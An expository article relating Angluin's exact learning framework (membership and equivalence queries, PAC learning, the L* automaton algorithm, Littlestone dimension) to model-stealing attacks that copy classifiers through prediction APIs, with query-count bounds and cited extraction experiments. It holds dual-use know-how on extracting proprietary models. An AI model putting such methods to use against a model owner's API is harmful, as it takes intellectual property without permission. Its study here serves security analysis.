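# Exact Learning with Membership and Equivalence Queries as a Model of Model Stealing

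## The two kinds of query and what counts as a stolen model

Exact learning is a branch of computational learning theory, the mathematical study of which functions a program can learn and what resources that takes. The learner must identify an unknown function exactly by asking questions about it. Dana Angluin developed the framework, first in a 1987 paper on finite automata (simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it) and then more generally in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). Angluin had in mind expert systems that would improve by questioning a human specialist, and the work does not discuss theft.

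Model stealing, or model extraction, is a later concern. A company trains a classifier, keeps it on its own servers and sells predictions through an API, the interface through which other programs send inputs and receive outputs. A customer who sends enough well-chosen inputs may be able to build a copy from the answers. The customer is in roughly the same position as Angluin's learner, who has to ask questions to learn about a function that someone else holds. We should therefore be able to use theorems about the number of questions to learn something about the number of API calls, though how much depends on the definitions.

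### Targets, classes and questions

The unknown function is called the *target*. In the simplest case, it labels each input positive or negative. The learner knows a set of functions that contains the target, called the *concept class*. A standard example, which Servedio (2025) uses in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, is the class of conjunctions, which are rules that label an input positive when every condition on a list holds. Over n yes-or-no features there are $3^n$ conjunctions, because for each feature a rule can require it to be 1, require it to be 0, or ignore it.

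The task is impractical unless the target is known to come from a limited class of functions. If the target could be any function on 4-bit strings, the labels of 15 strings would give no information about the label of the sixteenth, so the learner would have to ask about all 16.

Most classes contain both simple and complicated members, so theorists also measure the *size* of a target, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree or states in an automaton. An efficient learner may use more queries on a bigger target, as long as the number of queries grows at most polynomially with the target's size and n.

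In a *membership query*, the learner chooses an input and receives the target's label for it. The name comes from treating the target as the set of inputs it labels positive, so the label shows whether the input is a member of that set. Membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a record was in a model's training data, is unrelated. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis and receives either confirmation that it is correct or a *counterexample*, an input on which the hypothesis and the target disagree.

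Angluin illustrates both kinds of query with poker. The target is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. A membership query asks whether one particular hand beats another. An equivalence query proposes a rule, for instance that the first hand wins if it holds two or three cards of equal value. A pair of twos against a pair of jacks is a possible counterexample, because the first hand fits the rule but loses. The learner can't choose which counterexample it receives, so a method counts as successful only if it works even with the least helpful one.

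Angluin studied four further kinds of query, but membership and equivalence together became the standard combination. The 1987 paper had called a source that answers both a ["minimally adequate teacher"](#)

, a phrase that Angluin kept in 1988.

In *exact learning*, the learner must end with a hypothesis that agrees with the target on every input. Learning is *proper* if every hypothesis must belong to the concept class and *improper* if the learner may also use other functions.

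Leslie Valiant had proposed a more forgiving standard in 1984, *probably approximately correct* or PAC learning. Here a distribution D, unknown to the learner, generates random inputs, and the learner sees them with their labels. For any error ε and failure probability δ set in advance, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a hypothesis h that differs from the target f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the same distribution:

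$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) \neq f(x)] \leq \varepsilon.$$

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner must produce a hypothesis that errs on at most 1% of inputs in at least 95% of runs. Servedio explains that the definition needs to allow some error (ε) because ruling out every rare corner case could require seeing every input, and some chance of failure (δ) because a sample can always be unrepresentative.

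### Four queries or fifteen

Suppose a target labels each whole number from 1 to 16 positive if it is at least t and negative otherwise, where t is also between 1 and 16. There are 16 possible targets, and a well-chosen membership query halves the number remaining. If t is 11, a query on 8 returns negative, so t is at least 9. A query on 12 returns positive, so t is at most 12. A query on 10 returns negative, which leaves 11 and 12. A query on 11 returns positive, so t must be 11.

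That took four queries, and no method can always manage with three, because three yes-or-no answers can come out in only eight ways. (If the class also contained the function that is negative everywhere, there would be 17 targets and the worst case would be five.)

The same binary search works on a continuous line. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) uses it to show how many fewer labels a learner needs when it chooses its own inputs. Placing the threshold within error ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels with random examples, but only on the order of log(1/ε) when the learner chooses the inputs. For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten labels instead of a thousand.

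Another class also has 16 inputs and 16 possible targets. Its inputs are the 4-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, and each target is positive on exactly one of them. Halving no longer works, because a negative label rules out only one string.

Angluin proves that this class can force 15 queries by imagining an adversary who answers without having fixed a target in advance. The adversary keeps a list of strings that could still be the positive one, at first all 16. When the learner asks for the label of a string, the adversary answers "negative" and crosses that string off. When the learner proposes the hypothesis "positive only on 0110", the adversary rejects it, gives 0110 as the counterexample, and crosses 0110 off. Each query removes at most one string, so after 14 queries at least two remain, and all of them fit every answer given so far. A learner that stops and names one of them can be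 wrong, because the adversary can still make another the target. The learner therefore needs 15 queries in the worst case, and 15 are always enough.

This is legitimate because an honest source could have given any deterministic learner exactly the same answers if its target had been the last string left on the list from the start. Every such learner therefore has some fixed target on which it needs 15 queries.

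No adversary picks the positive string in a deployed model. If the string is random, a learner that tries strings one after another finds it within k queries with probability k/16, so eight queries give an even chance. This roughly halves the number of queries needed, but that number still grows exponentially with the length of the string. For n-bit strings, the adversary argument gives $2^n - 1$ queries, which is 1,023 for ten bits and 1,073,741,823 for thirty.

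Angluin also proves a more general version. Suppose a class contains N functions, and the set of inputs on which two of them are both positive is the same for every pair. If no permitted hypothesis is positive on exactly that set, the learner needs at least N − 1 membership and equivalence queries in the worst case. For functions with a single positive string, the shared set is empty.

The argument above depends on proper learning, because it requires every hypothesis to be positive on exactly one string. If the learner could also propose the function that is negative everywhere, it would need only one query instead of 15. That function disagrees with the target only on the positive string, so any correct counterexample must be that string.

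This trick requires equivalence queries, though. A learner with only membership queries submits no hypothesis until the end, so a wider choice of hypotheses doesn't help it, and its worst case stays at 15. This membership-only bound is the one that matters for someone attacking an API.

### Few queries, long computation

*Query complexity* is the number of queries a learner needs in the worst case, ignoring computing time. *Quantum versus Classical Learnability* calls a class exact learnable if polynomially many membership queries suffice, and *efficiently* exact learnable only if the whole computation also runs in polynomial time. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (2019) similarly defines the optimal number of queries for a class of trees as the number needed by a learner with unlimited computing power.

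An attack can need few queries but an enormous amount of memory. In the majority-vote strategy in Angluin's paper, the learner keeps a list of all the functions that fit the answers so far and proposes the function that gives each input the label favoured by most of the list. Any counterexample is an input on which the majority was wrong, so it eliminates at least half the list. Starting from N functions, the learner needs at most about $\log_2 N$ equivalence queries. For conjunctions over 30 features, N is $3^{30}$, or about 206 trillion. The bound is then only 47 queries, but storing the list would take an impractical amount of memory.

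Conjunctions allow a shortcut. The learner starts with all 60 possible conditions (each feature equal to 1, each feature equal to 0), which no input can satisfy together. After each counterexample, it deletes the conditions that the counterexample violates. Angluin shows that the surviving conditions give the same result as the majority vote without needing a list. The first counterexample deletes 30 conditions and every later one deletes at least one more, so the learner finishes within 32 equivalence queries with almost no computation.

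Richer classes may be harder to learn efficiently. Servedio points out that a polynomial number of random examples is enough to learn any Boolean circuit of polynomial size if computing time is unlimited, but finding a hypothesis that fits the examples is often computationally hard.

Conjunctions also show how much equivalence queries can reduce the number of queries a learner needs. A conjunction that mentions all 30 features is positive on exactly one string, so this class contains every target from the adversary argument. With membership queries alone, the learner therefore needs over a billion queries in the worst case, compared with 32 with equivalence queries.

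Most of that difference comes from knowing one input that the target labels positive. A learner with such an input can flip its 30 features one at a time. The rule contains a condition on a feature exactly when flipping that feature turns the label negative, so 30 membership queries suffice. A real attacker will often already have a positive input, such as a loan application that the model approved, so the billion-query bound, though correct, can badly overstate how well the model is protected.

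### The customer as learner

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues made the link to theft in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They extracted models from the commercial services of BigML and Amazon, targeting models they had trained in their own accounts. They noted that access to an API that returns only the predicted class, called *label-only access* here, matches the membership-query setting of learning theory. Each API call is a membership query, so extraction becomes a form of learning in which the target belongs to a known type of model and the labels contain no errors.

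Tramèr and colleagues also describe two limits of the comparison. The conceptual one is that PAC learning was meant to formalise learning from data, whereas a model thief is given a function to query and wants to determine it illicitly. The practical one, which their best attacks depend on, is that nearly all the services they reviewed returned *confidence values*, estimates of how likely the label is to be correct, and some accepted inputs with features missing.

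A confidence value can carry much more information than a two-class label, which carries at most one bit. Logistic regression, for example, computes a weighted sum of d features plus a constant and converts it into a probability. Each exact probability gives the attacker one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries recover the whole model. In experiments on two-class models, this took 41 queries on average. Confidence values also helped map decision trees. Attacks that used only labels still extracted close copies of several kinds of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

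Chandrasekaran and colleagues formalize the comparison. The attacker knows the concept class, sends at most q inputs of its own choosing, receives a label for each and outputs a function. The attack succeeds if, with high enough probability, the function's error against the target is at most ε. They observe that any learning algorithm that makes up its own inputs is also an extraction attack with the same query complexity, since the attacker can run it. This is nearly trivial mathematically, but it lets anyone studying model theft use many older learning algorithms. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017), a survey, lists eleven names under which different fields have studied the problem, including "group testing" and "guessing game".

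Daskalakis and Golowich (2024), in *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle*, put the relation more loosely, writing that papers on model stealing "roughly parallel" the older work on queries. That seems the right strength of claim, partly because thieves do not all want the same thing. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish four goals:

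- **Exact extraction** would recover the very same weights. Despite the name, it is not the counterpart of exact learning, and for many neural networks it is impossible from inputs and outputs. In a network of ReLU units (which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero), one can double everything entering a unit and halve everything leaving it without changing a single prediction.
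- **Functionally equivalent extraction** asks for a copy that gives the same output as the original on every input. With label-only access, this is exact learning.
- **Fidelity extraction** asks for agreement on most inputs from some chosen distribution, much as PAC learning does.
- **Task accuracy extraction** asks only that the copy be good at the job. It need not reproduce the original's mistakes.

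Whether an attack has worked can depend on the attacker's goal. Suppose the target is positive on only one 30-bit string. A copy that labels every input negative is wrong on just one of about a billion inputs, so its fidelity on uniformly random inputs is almost perfect, and the attacker can build it without making any queries. It still fails as exact learning, which requires agreement on every input. The error would hardly matter to an attacker who wants free predictions on ordinary inputs, but the copy would be useless to one searching for the single transaction that a fraud detector lets through.

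The distinction between proper and improper learning also applies to model stealing. Tramèr and colleagues mostly aimed for a copy of the same type as the target, and one of their experiments suggests why. The target was a softmax regression, the version of logistic regression for several classes, with 530 parameters. Using 530 queries, they extracted a softmax model that matched its labels on every input tested. When they instead used a neural network with 111,005 parameters and ten times as many queries, the copy matched 99.5% of the labels. This is one model on one data set, but it shows that copying a target with a different type of model can take more queries and still give a less accurate copy.

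The equivalence query has no such counterpart in practice. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left it out of their definition because none of the APIs they examined supported it. To support it, the owner would have to accept a rival model as input and report where it is wrong. Even a willing owner might be unable to do this. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two neural networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even given both sets of weights, so no efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP. The usual workaround, which *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) states as a theorem, is to settle for PAC learning and replace the equivalence queries with tests on random examples.

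Three assumptions remain even when the attacker uses only membership queries. One is that the attacker knows the model class. In 2016 Google did not disclose which training algorithm its prediction service used, and Amazon only partly documented how it processed inputs. Tramèr and colleagues handled this by guessing a class, extracting a model of that class and testing it. If the error was high, they tried another class. They could reuse the same query answers for each guess, but the method still requires the right class to be among the guesses.

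The answers also have to be truthful and repeatable, because a single wrong answer can make binary search fail. In the threshold example, where t was 11, suppose the first query wrongly returns a positive label for 8. The learner then considers only thresholds up to 8, receives correct negative labels for 4, 6 and 7, and reports 8 without any later answer revealing the mistake.

Finally, the attacker must be able to submit any input. Angluin saw a difficulty with this when a human expert answers the queries. A program learning to recognise tumours might be unable to construct an X-ray with exactly the features it needed to ask about. An API will usually label any input in the right format, however odd. But some services convert the customer's raw input into features before passing it to the model, and an attacker who controls only the raw input may be unable to produce the feature values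 the algorithm needs to query.

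## Replacing the equivalence query with random tests

Prediction APIs don't answer equivalence queries, so an attacker cannot directly run a method that needs them. The same problem comes up outside model stealing. Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025), in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, consider an analyst who wants to model which inputs a compiled program accepts. The analyst can run the program on any string but has no equivalence oracle to check the finished model.

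Angluin noted in 1988 that human experts may be unable to judge a complete rule correctly, and suggested random testing as a practical substitute for the equivalence query. An attacker can run these tests with only the API and a supply of unlabelled inputs.

### How the test works

To test a hypothesis h, the learner draws an input at random from some distribution D, sends it to the API, and compares the answer with h's label. If the two differ, the input is a counterexample, and the learner continues as if an equivalence query had returned it. If they agree, the learner draws another input. After a fixed number of agreements in a row, it accepts h and stops.

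The test can fail only by accepting a bad hypothesis. Suppose h disagrees with the target on more than a fraction ε of the inputs drawn from D. The two agree on a single draw with probability less than 1 − ε, so they agree on all q independent draws with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^q$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon q}$.

A learner that runs many tests has many chances to make this mistake. Angluin therefore makes each test stricter than the last, allowing the i-th test a failure probability of $\delta/2^i$. However many tests there are, these allowances add up to at most δ. Setting $e^{-\varepsilon q_i} = \delta/2^i$ and solving for the number of draws, as *Notes on CSPs and Polymorphisms* (2022) does, gives

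$$q_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right),$$

rounded up. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test takes 369 draws, the second 439 and the tenth 993. Ten tests take 6,813 draws at most, and usually fewer, because a test ends at the first disagreement.

Halving the error tolerance ε doubles the number of draws in every test, whereas making the failure probability δ a hundred times smaller adds only about 460 draws to each.

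The tests need to get stricter only when there is no known limit on how many the learner will run. If the limit is ten, each test can have an equal share of δ, which comes to 530 draws per test and 5,300 in total. In general, an exact learner that uses Q queries becomes an approximate one that uses on the order of (Q/ε) ln(Q/δ), according to *Agnostic Membership Query Learning with Nontrivial Savings* (2023).

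An attacker can sometimes save more API calls by labelling one pool of random inputs and using it for every test. The calculation above doesn't cover this, because later hypotheses depend on the pool. But if there are only N possible hypotheses, the chance that any bad one agrees with the whole pool is at most $N e^{-\varepsilon q}$. For the $3^{30}$ conjunctions over 30 features, this bound falls below 0.05 at 3,596 inputs. The elimination method from the previous section needs up to 32 equivalence queries, which would take up to 20,704 API calls with fresh inputs and equal shares of δ, but only 3,596 with a pool.

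### From exact to approximate learning, and back

Any class that is exactly learnable with membership and equivalence queries is also PAC learnable with membership queries and random examples, because random tests can replace the equivalence queries. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* states this theorem for efficient learners. The theorem holds for every distribution D, and the learner needs only samples from D, not a description of it. An attacker gets a random example by calling the API on a random input, so all the labels come through the ordinary interface.

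The theorem is most useful for classes that are hard to learn from random examples alone. As of 2023, nobody knew an efficient way to PAC learn monotone DNF formulas (an OR of several ANDs, with no negated features) from random examples. Angluin's method learns them exactly and efficiently using both kinds of query, so the theorem gives an efficient PAC method with membership queries.

The converse fails, as Angluin shows with the single-string class from the previous section, in which each target has one positive n-bit string. A PAC learner for this class draws a sample. If the sample contains a positive example, the learner outputs that string, which is exactly the target. If not, it outputs any string that is not in the sample.

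To see why this second answer is good enough, call a string common if D gives it probability above ε/2. Suppose the sample contained every common string. Then neither the true positive string, which never appeared, nor the one the learner named can be common. The hypothesis is wrong only on those two strings, so its error is at most ε. The chance of missing some common string is at most $2^n e^{-\varepsilon q/2}$, which is no more than δ when

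$$q \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(n \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

For 30-bit strings with the same ε and δ as before, this comes to about 4,760 examples, compared with over a billion queries for exact proper learning in the worst case.

An approximate learner becomes exact when the possible functions are far enough apart. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* proves that if any two permitted hypotheses disagree with probability greater than η, then PAC learning with ε = η identifies the target with probability at least 1 − δ. Two different thresholds on the numbers 1 to 16 disagree on at least one of the 16 numbers, so an error of 0.06 is small enough under uniform sampling. But two functions that are each positive on a single, different string disagree on only two of the $2^n$ strings, so for 30 bits ε would have to be below two in a billion.

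The same survey describes another replacement for the equivalence query that keeps learning exact. For some hypotheses, there is a small set of inputs whose labels rule out every other function in the class. If the hypothesis is that a threshold lies at 11, the learner needs to query only 10 and 11. The hypothesis is confirmed if 10 is negative and 11 is positive, and any other result supplies a counterexample. A method that uses m membership queries and e equivalence queries then needs at most m + es membership queries, where s is the size of the largest such set. Systematic test suites for automata follow this principle.

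Small sets of this kind don't always exist. The elimination method for conjunctions begins with a hypothesis that is negative on every string. To confirm it, a learner would have to query all $2^{30}$ strings, because for each string some conjunction is positive on that string alone. Random testing needs fewer queries only because it may accept the hypothesis while such a conjunction could still be the target.

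### Which inputs the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to inputs drawn from D, which the attacker chooses, and the original model's users may send quite different inputs. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) describes this mismatch as a major constraint on the attacker, who has no access to the distribution of the victim's training data and must query with a substitute.

How much this matters depends on how far apart the two distributions are. If no input is more than c times as likely among real users as under D, the copy's error for those users is at most cε. With c = 5, an error of 1% under D means an error of at most 5% for users. But if D is uniform over all possible pictures, nearly every draw looks like static, while users send photographs. In that case, c is so large that the bound is useless.

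Researchers therefore have to say which error they mean. Tramèr and colleagues reported each stolen copy's error both on test data resembling the original training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole feature space. They found 10,000 uniform draws sufficient. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that an attacker who makes up inputs isn't tied to any natural distribution. One alternative they describe for linear classifiers is to measure the distance between the copy's weights and the target's.

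Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, measured how misleading an attacker's own tests can be. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and copied them using up to 45,000 queries that returned only labels. Each simulated attacker held back 5,000 of its own pictures to test the copy. The researchers also tested the copy on 10,000 real CIFAR-10 test pictures.

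When the attacker used pictures from an image generator, its copy of the most accurate target matched 97.5% of the labels on the attacker's held-back pictures but only 74.0% on the real ones. With CINIC-10, a harder collection of pictures with the same classes, the copy matched more labels on the real pictures (91.8%) than on the attacker's (83.5%). With 5,000 pictures, chance would typically move the result by less than one percentage point, so it can't explain these gaps. The tests accurately measured the match on the attacker's pictures, but those pictures came from the wrong distribution. When the attacker had pictures from the original data set, the two scores were close.

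Passing the test with ε = 0.01 is strong evidence of a good copy only if the attacker can sample inputs that resemble real traffic. An attacker who already has thousands of genuine loan applications or customer emails is in a much better position than one who has to invent them, even if both make the same number of API calls.

### Random counterexamples and the Littlestone dimension

Random testing also changes which counterexamples the learner receives. The adversary in the previous section rejected "positive only on 0110" by returning 0110 itself, but the hypothesis and the target also disagree on the true positive string. If the counterexample is chosen uniformly at random from these two strings, it reveals the target half the time. The learner then needs about two counterexamples on average, however long the strings are.

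*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) extends this observation to other classes. The paper is motivated by companies that deploy a model, wait for users to flag bad answers, and update it, but the mathematics also applies to a thief testing a copy. Its results concern *symmetric* counterexample generators, for which swapping the hypothesis and the target would not change which counterexample is returned, or the probability of each one if the choice is random. Random counterexamples meet this condition because they depend only on where the two functions disagree. Taking the first disagreement from a fixed list of inputs also meets it, so the results cover an attacker who reuses a single pool in a fixed order.

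The number of rounds depends on the *Littlestone dimension* of the class, which is the depth of the deepest tree that meets the following conditions. Each branching point holds an input, with one branch for each of its two possible labels. Every path from top to bottom passes through the same number of inputs, and for each path, some function in the class gives exactly the labels along it.

The four thresholds on the numbers 1 to 4 have dimension 2. Consider a tree with 2 at the root. If 2 is negative, the threshold is 3 or 4, and the next question is 3. If 2 is positive, the threshold is 1 or 2, and the next question is 1. Each of the four paths fits exactly one threshold, so the dimension is at least 2. It can't be 3, because the eight paths of a depth-3 tree would need eight different functions.

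By the same reasoning, the 16 thresholds on the numbers 1 to 16 have dimension 4. The 16 functions with a single positive 4-bit string have dimension 1, even though they needed 15 queries in the previous section. Once the first question gets a positive label, one function remains, so the next question has only one possible answer. Littlestone introduced the dimension for learners that predict labels one at a time and learn from their mistakes, and it doesn't measure how many membership queries a class requires.

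For a finite class of Littlestone dimension d, Braverman and colleagues prove that a proper learner facing any symmetric generator needs at most 2d + 1 equivalence queries in expectation. They also construct a symmetric generator that forces every learner to use at least d/2 queries.

The proof of the upper bound tracks the functions that fit all the counterexamples so far. If these functions have dimension d, an input on which the hypothesis and the target disagree divides them into those that agree with the hypothesis on that input and those that agree with the target. The two groups can't both have dimension d, because placing the input above their two trees would make a tree of depth d + 1.

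The counterexample therefore lowers the dimension either with the target and hypothesis as they are or with the two swapped. If the target were random, the learner could draw its hypothesis from the same distribution. Both arrangements would then be equally likely, so the dimension would fall at least half the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result about two-player games, implies that one randomised strategy achieves this against every fixed target. Each reduction in dimension takes at most two rounds on average, and a final round confirms the answer.

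When counterexamples are random, there is also a deterministic strategy. For example, in the single-string class, the learner names the remaining string that is least likely under D. If that string is wrong, the true string is at least as likely as the named one to be the counterexample, so the learner finds it with probability at least one half.

This also shows why the class has to be finite. If the possible positive inputs are all the whole numbers and D gives n probability $2^{-n}$, there is no least likely number to name. For any number of rounds, some target is so large that the learner will almost certainly see only its own wrong guesses as counterexamples. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023), by Chase, Freitag and Reyzin, recovers a bound of order d, up to logarithmic factors, when the target comes from a known distribution and the learner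 needs to do well only on average.

Earlier bounds for random counterexamples depended on the size of the class. Bhatia's *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (2018) gives a method that eliminates at least half the remaining functions per round on average, so it needs about $\log_2 N$ counterexamples for N functions. The Littlestone dimension is never larger than $\log_2 N$ and can be far smaller. For the class of functions that are each positive on exactly one 30-bit string, $\log_2 N$ is 30 but the dimension is 1.

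Braverman and colleagues also consider counterexamples that arrive without the correct label, as when a user reports a wrong answer without giving the right one. With two possible labels this makes no difference, since the correct label must be the other one. With k labels, the expected number of rounds is at most of order d·k·log k, and for some concept classes no learner can do better. A thief who tests a copy through an API avoids this problem because the API returns the label.

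### What a counterexample costs in API calls

A sampling attacker receives random counterexamples, so the bound of 2d + 1 applies to its rounds, but not to the calls needed to find each counterexample. If the hypothesis and the target disagree with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p calls on average to find a disagreement. A copy that is wrong on 10% of inputs yields a counterexample after about ten calls, and one that is wrong on 0.1% after about a thousand. Braverman and colleagues note that a first disagreement after n calls suggests an error of about 1/n.

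For the single-string class with 30-bit strings and uniform sampling, the bound gives at most three rounds on average, but those rounds take about a billion calls. A wrong hypothesis disagrees with the target on only two of the roughly one billion strings, so each counterexample takes about 537 million calls to find on average, and the learner needs an average of two counterexamples. Trying the strings one after another would take about half a billion calls on average.

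An attacker who accepts an error of 1% would stop long before that, after 369 agreements, almost certainly with the wrong positive string.

The round bound also excludes computing time. The general strategy requires the learner to calculate Littlestone dimensions, which can be very slow, and to know how the generator chooses counterexamples. An attacker who draws uniformly random inputs knows their distribution, but one who collects pictures from the web can only sample from theirs. Braverman and colleagues leave the latter case for future work.

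## Finite automata, and neural networks approximated by automata

Researchers have applied Angluin's 1987 method for learning finite automata to bank cards, network protocols and neural networks. A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a finite number of states. It consists of an alphabet, a set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol. The DFA accepts a string if reading it from the start state ends in an accepting state. A *regular language* is the set of all strings that a given DFA accepts.

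For example, suppose the target accepts a string of a's and b's when the number of a's is divisible by 3. A DFA for this language needs three states, one for each remainder (0, 1 or 2). Each a moves the automaton to the next remainder, each b leaves the state unchanged, and remainder 0 is the start state and the only accepting state.

An outsider can't see the states but can infer something about them from the labels. If two strings lead to the same state, appending the same suffix to both must give two strings with the same label. The strings a and aa are both rejected, but appending a to each gives aa, which is rejected, and aaa, which is accepted. The suffix a separates the two strings, so they must lead to different states. According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, if we group all strings that no suffix can separate, the number of groups equals the number of states in the smallest DFA for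 the language. Angluin's algorithm, L\*, looks for one string from each group and enough suffixes to tell the groups apart.

### The table

L\* stores the answers to its membership queries in a table. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a suffix. Each cell holds the label of the string formed by its prefix followed by its suffix, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The learner keeps a set S of prefixes that represent the states found so far. The table has a row for each prefix in S and for each string made by appending one symbol to a prefix in S.

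The learner can build an automaton only when the table is *closed* and *consistent*. The table is closed if every one-symbol extension of a member of S has the same row as some member of S. If an extension has no match, the learner has found a new state and adds the extension to S. The table is consistent if, whenever two members of S have the same row, adding the same symbol to both gives two equal rows. If the new rows differ, the two original prefixes lead to different states, and the learner adds a suffix that separates them.

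The hypothesis then has one state for each distinct row in S. Its start state is the row of the empty string ε. Reading a symbol x in the state for prefix s leads to the state for sx, and a state accepts if its row has a 1 in the column for ε.

On the divisible-by-3 target, the learner starts with ε as the only member of S and the only suffix. It learns that the target accepts ε and b and rejects a. No member of S has the row 0, so the table isn't closed, and the learner adds a to S. It then queries aa and ab, and the target rejects both. The table is now closed and consistent. The first hypothesis has two states and accepts exactly the strings that contain no a.

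The teacher rejects this hypothesis and returns the counterexample aaa. L\* adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to S, which now contains ε, a, aa and aaa, and labels the new extensions. This exposes an inconsistency. The prefixes a and aa both have the row 0, but adding an a to each gives aa with row 0 and aaa with row 1. The learner therefore adds the suffix a as a second column:

| Prefix | Followed by ε | Followed by a |
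|---|---|---|
| ε (in S) | 1 | 0 |
| a (in S) | 0 | 0 |
| aa (in S) | 0 | 1 |
| aaa (in S) | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 0 |
| aab | 0 | 1 |
| aaaa | 0 | 0 |
| aaab | 1 | 0 |

The table has three distinct rows, 10, 00 and 01, which correspond to the remainders 0, 1 and 2. It is closed and consistent, and the second hypothesis is correct. The whole run takes two equivalence queries and the labels of 14 different strings.

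### Why n equivalence queries are enough

If the smallest DFA for the target has n states, L\* needs at most n equivalence queries. Two prefixes that lead to the same state of this DFA have the same row, so the table has at most n distinct rows. It remains to show that every counterexample adds at least one distinct row.

Suppose a counterexample w added no new distinct row. The states and transitions would stay the same, so the learner would build the same hypothesis again. But a hypothesis agrees with its table on every string in S, because reading such a string symbol by symbol leads to that string's row. Since w is now in S with its true label, the new hypothesis classifies w correctly and the old one didn't, so the two can't be the same. The number of distinct rows therefore grows with every rejection. It starts at 1 or more, so there can be at most n − 1 rejections before the correct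 hypothesis.

The number of membership queries depends on the length m of the longest counterexample. L\* adds up to m prefixes to S each time, so S can grow to n + m(n − 1) strings. With k symbols in the alphabet and at most n suffixes, the table has at most

$$(1+k)\,\bigl(n + m(n-1)\bigr)\,n$$

cells, which is on the order of $kmn^2$.

*Model Learning* (D'Souza, 2020) reproduces pages of a 2017 review by the computer scientist Frits Vaandrager. The review credits Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire with a more efficient way to use a counterexample, which adds one well-chosen suffix to the table instead of all the counterexample's prefixes. To find the suffix, the learner replaces the first i symbols of the counterexample with the prefix that represents the state the hypothesis reaches after reading them, and queries the resulting string. For i = 0, this string is the counterexample itself,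 with its true label. When every symbol has been replaced, the label is the wrong one that the hypothesis gave the counterexample. The label must therefore change at some i in between, and binary search finds such an i with about $\log_2 m$ queries for a counterexample of length m.

In the counterexample aaa, replacing the first symbol with the representative of the state it reaches leaves aaa, which the target accepts. The first two symbols lead the hypothesis to the state represented by a, so the learner replaces them with a and queries aa, which the target rejects. The suffix a therefore separates a from aa, which the hypothesis had assigned to the same state. The learner adds aa to S and a to the suffixes, and doesn't need the rows for aaaa and aaab.

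The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* shows that, with this change, the learner needs at most about $(1+k)n^2 + n\log_2 m$ membership queries. For a target with $n = 100$ states, an alphabet of $k = 10$ symbols and counterexamples of up to $m = 1{,}000$ symbols, the bound falls from about 109 million queries to about 111,000.

The same counterexample may now refute more than one hypothesis. In the Oxford lecture's example, the target accepts strings in which the number of b's leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The string bbb refutes the first hypothesis, and the second hypothesis also misclassifies it. An attacker who finds counterexamples by sampling should therefore recheck the old ones, which requires no API calls, before testing new inputs.

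Later algorithms reduced the number of redundant queries further, and in 2017 Vaandrager considered one of them, TTT, the most efficient. Running queries in parallel helps only to a limited extent. Balcázar, Díaz and colleagues proved that even with a polynomial number of parallel processors, a learner needs on the order of n/log n time steps to identify an n-state DFA. An attacker with thousands of API accounts would therefore still have to wait for some answers before choosing the next queries.

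Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, wrote L\* in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and proved the running code correct. Their proof separates the assumption that the teacher returns only genuine counterexamples from the assumption that it confirms only correct hypotheses. The first is enough to prove that the algorithm stops and that its result never has more states than the smallest correct DFA. The second is needed only to prove that the result is correct.

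This is useful for an attacker who replaces equivalence queries with random tests, since such tests find genuine counterexamples but may miss some. The attack will still end, and if the copy is wrong, it has too few states because it has merged states of the target that no test distinguished.

### Passwords and fingerprints

A learner cannot identify a regular language from membership queries alone, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of labels, as a lecture from the University of Warsaw explains. If the learner knows that the target DFA has at most n states, finitely many queries are enough, because any two DFAs of that size that recognize different languages differ on some string of length at most 2n − 2. The learner could query every string up to that length, but there are exponentially many of them.

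No method can avoid this in the worst case, because an automaton may accept only one string, which then works like a password. A DFA that accepts only one 30-bit string needs 32 states: one for each number of correct bits read so far, from 0 to 30, and one for failure. As with the single-string functions earlier, a learner with only membership queries may need over a billion of them to find the string. One equivalence query can reveal it, and about 3,200 membership queries are then enough to work out the rest of the automaton.

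The hard part is finding strings that reach every state. If S already contains a string leading to each state of the target, the learner can build the correct automaton with membership queries alone, by repairing the table until it is closed and consistent. An attacker who has recorded enough genuine traffic may already have these strings, but one who has to guess them may never get past the first few states of the password.

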